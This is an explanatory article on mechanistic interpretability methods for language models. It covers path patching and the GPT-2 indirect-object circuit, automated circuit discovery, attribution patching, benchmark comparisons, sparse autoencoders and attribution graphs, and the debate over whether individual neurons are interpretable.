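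These percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 generated lines for each. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%. The difference between the models is more certain, because Ma and Rui found it again on a larger set of prompts when they added the average difference between two rhyme groups to the residual stream. Doing this at the newline produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in Gemma across layers 30 to 40, but still had no clear effect in the other two models.

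## How are components assembled into a circuit?

Path patching measures one connection at a time, so researchers build a circuit by repeating the measurement, working backwards from the output. At each stage, they look for earlier components that feed the ones they have already found. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls their work the standard for manual tracing.

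The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct name is Mary. The average logit difference across all the prompts was 3.56.

### From the answer back to the names

A simple procedure gives the right answer: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out each step.

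The researchers started with the three heads that most directly support "Mary", which they called name mover heads. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name and passed it through a head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

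The four heads that steer the name movers' attention work at the last token and attend mostly to the second "John". Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. They then patched the connections that supply the information these heads copy, and found two more kinds of head at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token just after it, "went", using information that previous token heads write there.

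| Class of head | Where it works | What it attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | Copies information about "John" one token along |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | last token | second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
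| Name mover | last token | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | last token | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | last token | varies | Takes over if researchers ablate the name movers |

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each of these heads matters only at certain token positions, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

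### What correct answers could not show

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes a different mechanism that could produce the same answers, in which a head carries the name "John" to the last token and the model then copies any earlier name that isn't "John". Patching the residual stream wouldn't rule this out, because information about the repeated name moves from the second "John" to the last token under both mechanisms.

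To test what information the duplicate token and induction heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the repeated name had first appeared in a different place. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, rather than which name it is.

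Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model rejects names that appear twice, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a similar sentence about John, the share was 0.4%. This supports the general account, but they concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" on these prompts, which the circuit doesn't explain.

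The 26 heads don't do the task alone. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running normally. The model still did well when they ablated any single MLP except the first, but failed when they ablated all the MLPs after the first.

### Two scores for a circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average from sentences that contain three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

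Researchers now usually measure this against a baseline in which they ablate everything. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, $M$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit, $\overline{C}$ everything outside it and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. If $m$ is the average logit difference when only the named part keeps its normal activations, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

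An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose the logit difference is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.2 with only the circuit intact and 1.6 with only the circuit ablated. Then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{4.2 - 1}{5 - 1} = 0.8 \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{1.6 - 1}{5 - 1} = 0.15$$

The circuit alone can produce 80% of the behaviour, and the model without the circuit can produce 15%.

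A circuit's faithfulness and completeness scores needn't add up to 1. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough on its own, a circuit with one copy has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because the other copy still works when researchers ablate the circuit.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and model did behave alike when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed. But when the researchers searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, they found some that left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is missing something important.

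They also tried a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have picked it. But the simpler completeness tests showed that it left out more than the 26-head circuit did.

### Removing edges one at a time

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so in 2023 Conmy and colleagues introduced an automatic method called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. Because each node reads a sum of earlier outputs, the algorithm can change one term in that sum for one node without changing it for the others.

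ACDC works as follows:

1. Start with every edge in place, and choose a threshold for how much damage to accept.
2. Go to the output, and later to each earlier node in turn.
3. For each edge into that node, replace the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted prompt.
4. If this changes the model's output by less than the threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Skip any node that no longer has a path to the output.

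The edges that remain form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect the circuit it finds. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, ACDC removes the first one it tests because the second still works. It then keeps the second because nothing else can replace it, so the finished circuit includes only one of the model's two routes.

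The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Wu and Barez (2026) report in *Query Circuits* that methods of this kind need two forward passes, or full runs of the model, to score each edge. They count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so one prompt takes about 65,000 passes. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, still a small model by current standards, has 386,713 edges and would need about 770,000.

### Estimating every patch at once

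Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. Let $f(a)$ be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt when one component's activation is set to $a$. Ordinary activation patching changes $a$ from its corrupted value to its clean value and measures the change in $f$. If $f$ were a straight line, its slope at the corrupted value would be enough to predict that change:

$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{corr}}}$$

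The estimate is the change in activation times the gradient of the metric. For example, the plural neuron in pythia-1b averages about −0.1 on singular nouns and 3.3 on plural ones. If the gradient of the logit difference with respect to this neuron were 0.2, patching in the plural value should raise the logit difference by about $3.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. (The gradient is invented.)

Two forward passes, one for each prompt, give the change in every activation, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation. These three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every possible single patch. Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than running a patch for each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

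The same calculation works for edges. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Researchers call this edge attribution patching, or EAP.

The estimate fails when the slope at the corrupted value is very different from the average slope between that value and the patched-in one. Suppose the plural neuron affects the logit difference only through a later neuron that adds $\max(0, a - 1)$ to it. Patching $a$ from −0.1 to 3.3 raises the logit difference by 2.3. But the later neuron is off when $a$ is −0.1, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0.

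Missing an important component is more harmful than giving an unimportant one a high score. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidates and then checking them with real patches. That check would expose an unimportant component with a high score, but it would not catch an important component that scored zero, because that component would never become a candidate.

Nanda found that the estimate is reasonable for small activations, such as a single head's output, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. This is partly because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. A large patch changes the scale as well as the contents, and a linear estimate can't capture both.

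*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates with the effects of real patches on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, about what random numbers would give.

### Two ways to improve the estimate

Integrated gradients can score components as well as the words of a prompt, by averaging the slopes at several points between the corrupted and clean values and multiplying by the difference between those values. In the example above, five evenly spaced steps put $a$ at 0.58, 1.26, 1.94, 2.62 and 3.3. The slope is 0 at the first point and 1 at the other four, so the average slope is 0.8. Multiplying this by the total change in $a$, 3.4, gives an estimate of 2.72. With ten steps the estimate is 2.38, close to the true value of 2.3.

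There are two main versions for circuits. One moves the activations from corrupted to clean one layer at a time, so the computation it needs grows with the number of layers. The other moves the vectors for the prompt's tokens, which changes the activations as a result, and needs less computation. However, Arora and colleagues point out that the second version multiplies an average slope by the total change in activation, which is accurate only if the activation changes at a steady rate along the way.

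RelP takes a different approach and needs only one backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. In practice, this means treating some parts of the network as constants during the backward pass:

- The rescaling before each layer keeps the value it had on that prompt.
- Attention weights stay fixed, so a head simply passes on a weighted sum.
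- A neuron's nonlinear function becomes multiplication by a fixed number.

Many current MLPs also multiply two signals, and RelP halves the gradient there. If the signals are 3 and 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each signal by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total, which counts the product twice. Halving the gradients gives each signal 3, for a total of 6.

With these changes, the correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found improvements in seven other models, although the gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP wouldn't fix the toy example, because it replaces a neuron that is off on the corrupted prompt with multiplication by zero.

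These circuit discovery methods score edges one at a time and then combine the highest-scoring ones. This would be a problem even if each patch's effect were estimated perfectly, because changing two edges together can have quite a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, as with the AND and OR gates.

### Comparing the methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its four kinds of task are indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models tested are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

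Each discovery method ranks the model's edges, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It ablates everything outside each circuit with activations from a matched prompt and measures faithfulness. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

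The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit favours the correct answer more strongly, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when the circuit favours it about as strongly as the full model does. CMD is more relevant for explaining a model, because a circuit can raise its CPR by leaving out attention heads that reduce the preference for the correct answer.

Suppose a useless ranking gives circuits that recover nothing until they contain half the edges, then improve steadily until they match the model. The first half of the edges contributes 0.5 to the CMD and the second half contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.75. In practice, circuits from random rankings scored about 0.75.

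The table gives CMD scores from Mueller and colleagues, with RelP's scores from Arora and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Llama, names | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, harder science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching on whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
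| EAP with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| RelP on edges | not tested | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Choosing edges works much better than choosing whole components, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues found that, among the edge methods, integrated gradients over inputs did best on average. In Arora and colleagues' results, RelP only ties with plain EAP on Llama, where both average 0.08 across five tasks, although they call RelP the best method on the benchmark. On the older tasks, the methods score almost the same. A newer method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) also scored about the same as EAP and its integrated-gradients version.

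Exact patching of every edge did not always give the best results. On indirect-object identification, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen, where integrated gradients over inputs scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it scores each edge separately.

They also trained a model to use a known circuit for indirect-object identification, so that they could check each method's ranking of edges against that circuit. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Integrated gradients over activations scored 0.81, plain EAP 0.73 and integrated gradients over inputs 0.71. Exact patching scored 0.28, which is worse than guessing. This is a single artificial model, but it shows that the method with the best average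 CMD isn't necessarily the best at finding the true edges.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports later entries that improved on some of these results. One team dropped edges whose scores changed sign when they resampled the prompts. This reduced CMD slightly on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama, CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team averaged the scores of four methods and raised the CPR for GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification from 1.85 to 2.43. Averaged across all sizes, those circuits preferred the right name about 2.4 times as strongly as the full model did, so they are a poor guide to the strength of the model's own preference.

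*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest comparison and introduces JuntaLearner, a method that patches many components at once instead of scoring them separately. JuntaLearner draws random sets of components, measures each set's joint effect, and makes the members of effective sets more likely to appear in later draws. The sets start large and shrink during the search. On the benchmark's public test data, JuntaLearner had a better CMD than Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method, but a worse CPR. Both methods rank whole components, so this result doesn't show how they compare with the best edge methods.

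Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise the benchmark's scores for giving too little weight to small circuits. Both CPR and CMD give circuits with 1% to 2% of the components the same weight as circuits with 50% to 51%, although nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour by the larger size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a summary score that favours small circuits and two further measures. The first is the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers patch the circuit, which is 1 minus the completeness score above. The second subtracts from that share the damage the patch does to unrelated tasks, because patching a circuit full of general-purpose heads would disrupt almost any task.

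The more faithful of two circuits may not be the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size found by ACDC, EAP, EAP with integrated gradients, and a method that learns which edges to keep. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful circuit agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. Some disagreement between the two measures is expected, because they measured faithfulness over all the output probabilities and agreement only over the chosen answer. Their agreement test also replaces everything outside the circuit, so it can't show which circuit is closer to what the intact model does. Still, small differences in faithfulness are a weak reason to prefer one circuit to another. *CircuitKIT* (2026) adds that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of the discovery methods.

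### Circuits for a single prompt

The circuits discussed so far describe how a model handles a whole family of prompts. Explaining why it gave a particular answer to one prompt requires a circuit for that prompt, which Wu and Barez call a query circuit.

They found that the usual faithfulness score is unreliable here. On one marketing question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the measure was the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three. It was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the corrupted prompt and 0.10 for a circuit with 5,000 edges. With the corrupted prompt as the baseline, faithfulness is

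$$\frac{0.10 - (-0.16)}{-0.04 - (-0.16)} = \frac{0.26}{0.12} \approx 2.2$$

The circuit leans towards the correct answer and the model leans slightly away from it, yet the score is more than twice the ideal value of 1. Wu and Barez instead use

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M) - L(C)}{L(M) - L(M')}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

where $L(M)$, $L(C)$ and $L(M')$ are the measures for the model, the circuit and the model on the corrupted prompt. The score always lies between 0 and 1, and it penalises a circuit equally for falling short of the model and for exceeding it. The circuit in this example is further from the model than the corrupted prompt is, so it scores 0.

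Finding a good query circuit is also harder than finding one for a whole task. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, circuits found by integrated gradients recovered about 65% of the model's performance on indirect-object identification as a whole, but less than 50% on individual prompts. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the method needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model, to do better than a random choice of edges. Averaging over many prompts hides the errors in each edge's score, but with a single prompt there is nothing to average.

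Wu and Barez noticed that when the search failed on a prompt, a search on a paraphrase sometimes found a small circuit that worked on the original. They therefore generate several candidate circuits and keep the most faithful one. With this method, 1.3% of the edges recovered an average of about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question, so small circuits for ordinary questions exist. But some of that 60% may be luck, because the method chooses the candidate that does best on one prompt, with no others to test it on.

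Query circuits still depend on a well-chosen corrupted prompt that removes the fact or cue the model needs. *CircuitKIT* describes the need to pair each original prompt with a corrupted one as the main practical obstacle to applying circuit discovery beyond a few standard tasks. When a user types a new question, somebody has to decide which words to change, and that choice partly determines which edges the search can find.

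## Should circuits be built from neurons or from learned features?

The circuit discovery methods compared above usually treat each MLP as a single node. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so knowing that one MLP matters leaves a lot unexplained. To explain more, researchers have to divide the MLP into smaller parts. Neurons are the obvious choice because researchers can ablate them without training anything new. But a circuit made of neurons explains a prediction only if someone can work out what each neuron does.

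### One neuron, several concepts

Neuron 3793 in pythia-1b is easy to label because it responds to plural nouns, but other neurons are harder. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. If ablating it changes a prediction, the researcher still doesn't know which of its meanings mattered.

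The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Here is how two neurons could represent three concepts, if their activations can be negative:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| HTTP request | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three kinds of text, so no single label fits it. Identifying Korean text requires both neurons together.

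A later layer can still distinguish the concepts. To score a concept, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the value in that concept's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with 0. On Korean text, this gives 1 for Korean and 0 for the other two. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, the Korean score falls only to about 0.75, so ablating one neuron makes the concept look less important than it is. The scheme works less well when concepts occur together. For example, a citation in Korean scores 0.5 instead of 1 for each of those two concepts.

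Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, although there are as many neurons as concepts.

The same post describes an early attempt to label neurons automatically. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, but only 5,203 of them (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activation. A model's design also affects how easy its neurons are to interpret. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of earlier research, changing the nonlinearity raised the share of neurons for which people could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, but it may have made some other concepts harder to find.

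### Learning a new set of units

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to find the concepts mixed together in them. For an activation vector $x$, a common version computes

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The vector $f$ usually has many more entries than $x$, and each entry is the activation of one feature. The function $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

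$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of $x$, and the second penalises many active features. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could learn one direction for each row of the table and activate only the Korean feature on Korean text.

Researchers have to label the autoencoder's features themselves, as they would neurons, by looking at passages that activate a feature and deciding what the passages have in common.

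An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but not how an MLP computed them. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through sparse features, so it can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that several layers pass along may then need only one feature instead of one at each layer.

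All these methods leave some reconstruction error, because $\hat{x}$ only approximates $x$. The features also depend on how researchers train the dictionary, and researchers can't check them against the model's true features because nobody knows what those are. A larger dictionary may split a "plural noun" feature into separate features for people, animals and tools. It may also learn a feature for "parents" that makes the plural feature stop responding to that word, a problem called absorption. Someone who ablated the plural feature would then wrongly conclude that plurality doesn't matter after "The parents".

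Features that look meaningful may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion in photographs of people. Autoencoders may find plausible features in a random network because the network preserves some of the structure of the text it is given. A feature that is easy to interpret therefore needs the same causal tests as a neuron.

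### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues built their attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the one for 36 plus 59, with a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million features. The main steps are:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and attention weights.
2. Replace the MLP neurons with the transcoder's features. This gives the replacement model.
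3. Compare the two models' activations and add error nodes for the differences.
4. Hold the attention weights and error nodes fixed, and calculate how much each node contributes to later features and to the answer's logit.
5. Remove nodes and edges that contribute little.
6. Label the remaining features and group those with related meanings and similar roles into "supernodes".

Fixing the attention weights makes the fourth step much simpler. Before its nonlinearity, each feature then receives a weighted sum of earlier activations, so the contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

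$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight along the direct routes between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from "Dallas" features, 1 from other features and 0.5 from error nodes. The errors then supply one ninth of its input. Researchers can measure that share, but they can't say what the errors represent.

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph also can't explain why a head attends to a particular token. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a graph could include plural information moving from "keys" to the last token without explaining why a head attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet".

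### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" wouldn't show which method the model uses, because either could produce "Sacramento".

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote capital cities as answers. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both support "say Austin". The researchers conclude that this two-step route exists alongside a shortcut.

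The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They inhibited each group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values, a stronger change than setting them to zero. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

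They then replaced the intermediate step. They ran the Oakland prompt to find "California" features, returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited "Texas" and activated "California". The model then output "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger interventions.

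Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before they measured these effects, so they couldn't adjust their choices to fit the results. But some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions isn't evidence for the graph, because the procedure holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that the direct effects before that layer will match. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the final answer will change to "Sacramento", and the researchers treat changes in output as their most important evidence.

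The Dallas example also comes from the set of prompts, about a quarter of those tried, for which the graphs gave satisfying insight, and Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases a biased sample. The example is good evidence that Claude can take an intermediate step without writing it down, but it gives little reason to expect that a graph would explain Claude's response to another prompt.

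### Measuring neurons before the MLP mixes them

Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits need learned features. They noticed that earlier comparisons had often measured "neurons" at the MLP's output, after the layer had summed its neurons' output vectors.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights (1, −1, 3, 2). It adds 2, −2, 6 and 4 to four coordinates of the output. A circuit made of output coordinates needs four nodes to capture this signal, while a circuit made of neurons needs only one. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron writes to 4,096 coordinates.

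The researchers compared the two measuring points, and several sparse autoencoders, on four types of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. One type used prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", and another used ones like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should agree with "athlete". For each type, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones. They replaced the other nodes' activations with averages and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. The autoencoders had eight times as many features as the vectors they reconstructed had dimensions.

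Measuring the activations instead of the outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits, but RelP removed this difference. About 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the roughly 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The comparison gave the autoencoders an advantage, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a node, which supplies information missing from the features.

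Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, neurons remained competitive even with an autoencoder with about 65,000 features. These results are strong evidence that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits for subject-verb agreement.

Even so, the figure of 200 understates the circuits' complexity. They contain only MLP neurons and leave the attention heads running, so they don't explain how information moves between words. They also have many connections, or edges. In a separate test that started with 1,000 neurons and up to 500,000 possible edges for each prompt, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

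Some neurons have clear roles. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 has negative activations on plural English subjects and seems to have positive ones on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". The automatic description of its negative activations includes "direct references to objects or concepts", which gives a reader little reason to connect the neuron with agreement.

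### The Texas circuit with 257 neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas study with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For each question, they used RelP to score every neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, but excluded 12 that were always active and appeared in every dataset they traced.

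For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those found in Claude, although the model and the units are different.

The researchers already knew the six groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons that met the threshold, which makes the match less surprising. The simplified circuit doesn't explain what the other 234 neurons do.

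Steering gives better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4 and checked whether the model's most likely answer changed. It did for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. But the researchers chose one multiplier for each group from a wide range, which made it easier to find an effect.

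They ran a more systematic test on a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23. Its automatic description was the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Across all 50 questions, they multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". One neuron can therefore have a large and consistent effect on this task. The switch to "Texas" also suggests that the model had already computed the state and needed this neuron to get from there to the capital.

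### Approximate features or too many neurons?

A neuron circuit has no reconstruction error, because its nodes are parts of the original model. Researchers can also study the same neurons throughout training, while a feature dictionary may need retraining as the model changes. These are good reasons to start with neurons when the aim is to find which parts of a model drive a prediction. Intervening on a feature changes the original model too, but it tests a direction learned by another network, and that direction may involve many neurons.

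Features have an advantage for explaining the computation to people. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for people to interpret easily. They want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups, which is partly what features were meant to do. But the feature graphs also needed manual grouping, so neither approach produces a six-part diagram by itself.

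The case for neurons would be stronger if most of them had one understandable job.

### Are neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI start-up Goodfire, argued in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most do. Cammarata helped produce some of the best-known early evidence for polysemantic neurons and superposition, but now thinks the field misread it.

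The essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B and count the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from GPT-2, because the models, tools and standards are different. Having "one main job" is a looser requirement than having a short explanation that accounts for half of the variation in a neuron's activation. Cammarata says the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. One neuron, for instance, responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

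Cammarata explains many apparently mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to more related things. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". That phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the responses look unrelated to anyone who hasn't followed the neuron through training.

The essay also returns to InceptionV1, an early image model with a famous neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were originally easy to interpret, but Cammarata found that 99% to 100% were after improvements to the architecture that left the model's size and training data unchanged. This supports the view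 that some polysemanticity comes from a model's design, but an image model is weak evidence about language models.

Other researchers disagreed with the essay. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought it used the word "readable" too loosely. The summary in *Media Monitor* adds that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. Hilton's figure could be right even if most neurons have a clear function, since knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how they work together.

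In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with more detailed experiments at Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those selected MLPs, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

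Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does and gave it to another model. With the description, that model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test is fairly easy because the other passages were random text, and even a vague description can separate texts about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, the model used the description to predict a neuron's activation at each token. Inserting the predictions after ablating the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable. That result applies to strong activations, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

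### One output for two inputs

A neuron may look polysemantic because researchers describe the text that activates it rather than its effect on the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 promotes the word "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have little in common, but the neuron has the same effect. Its automatic description doesn't mention "John".

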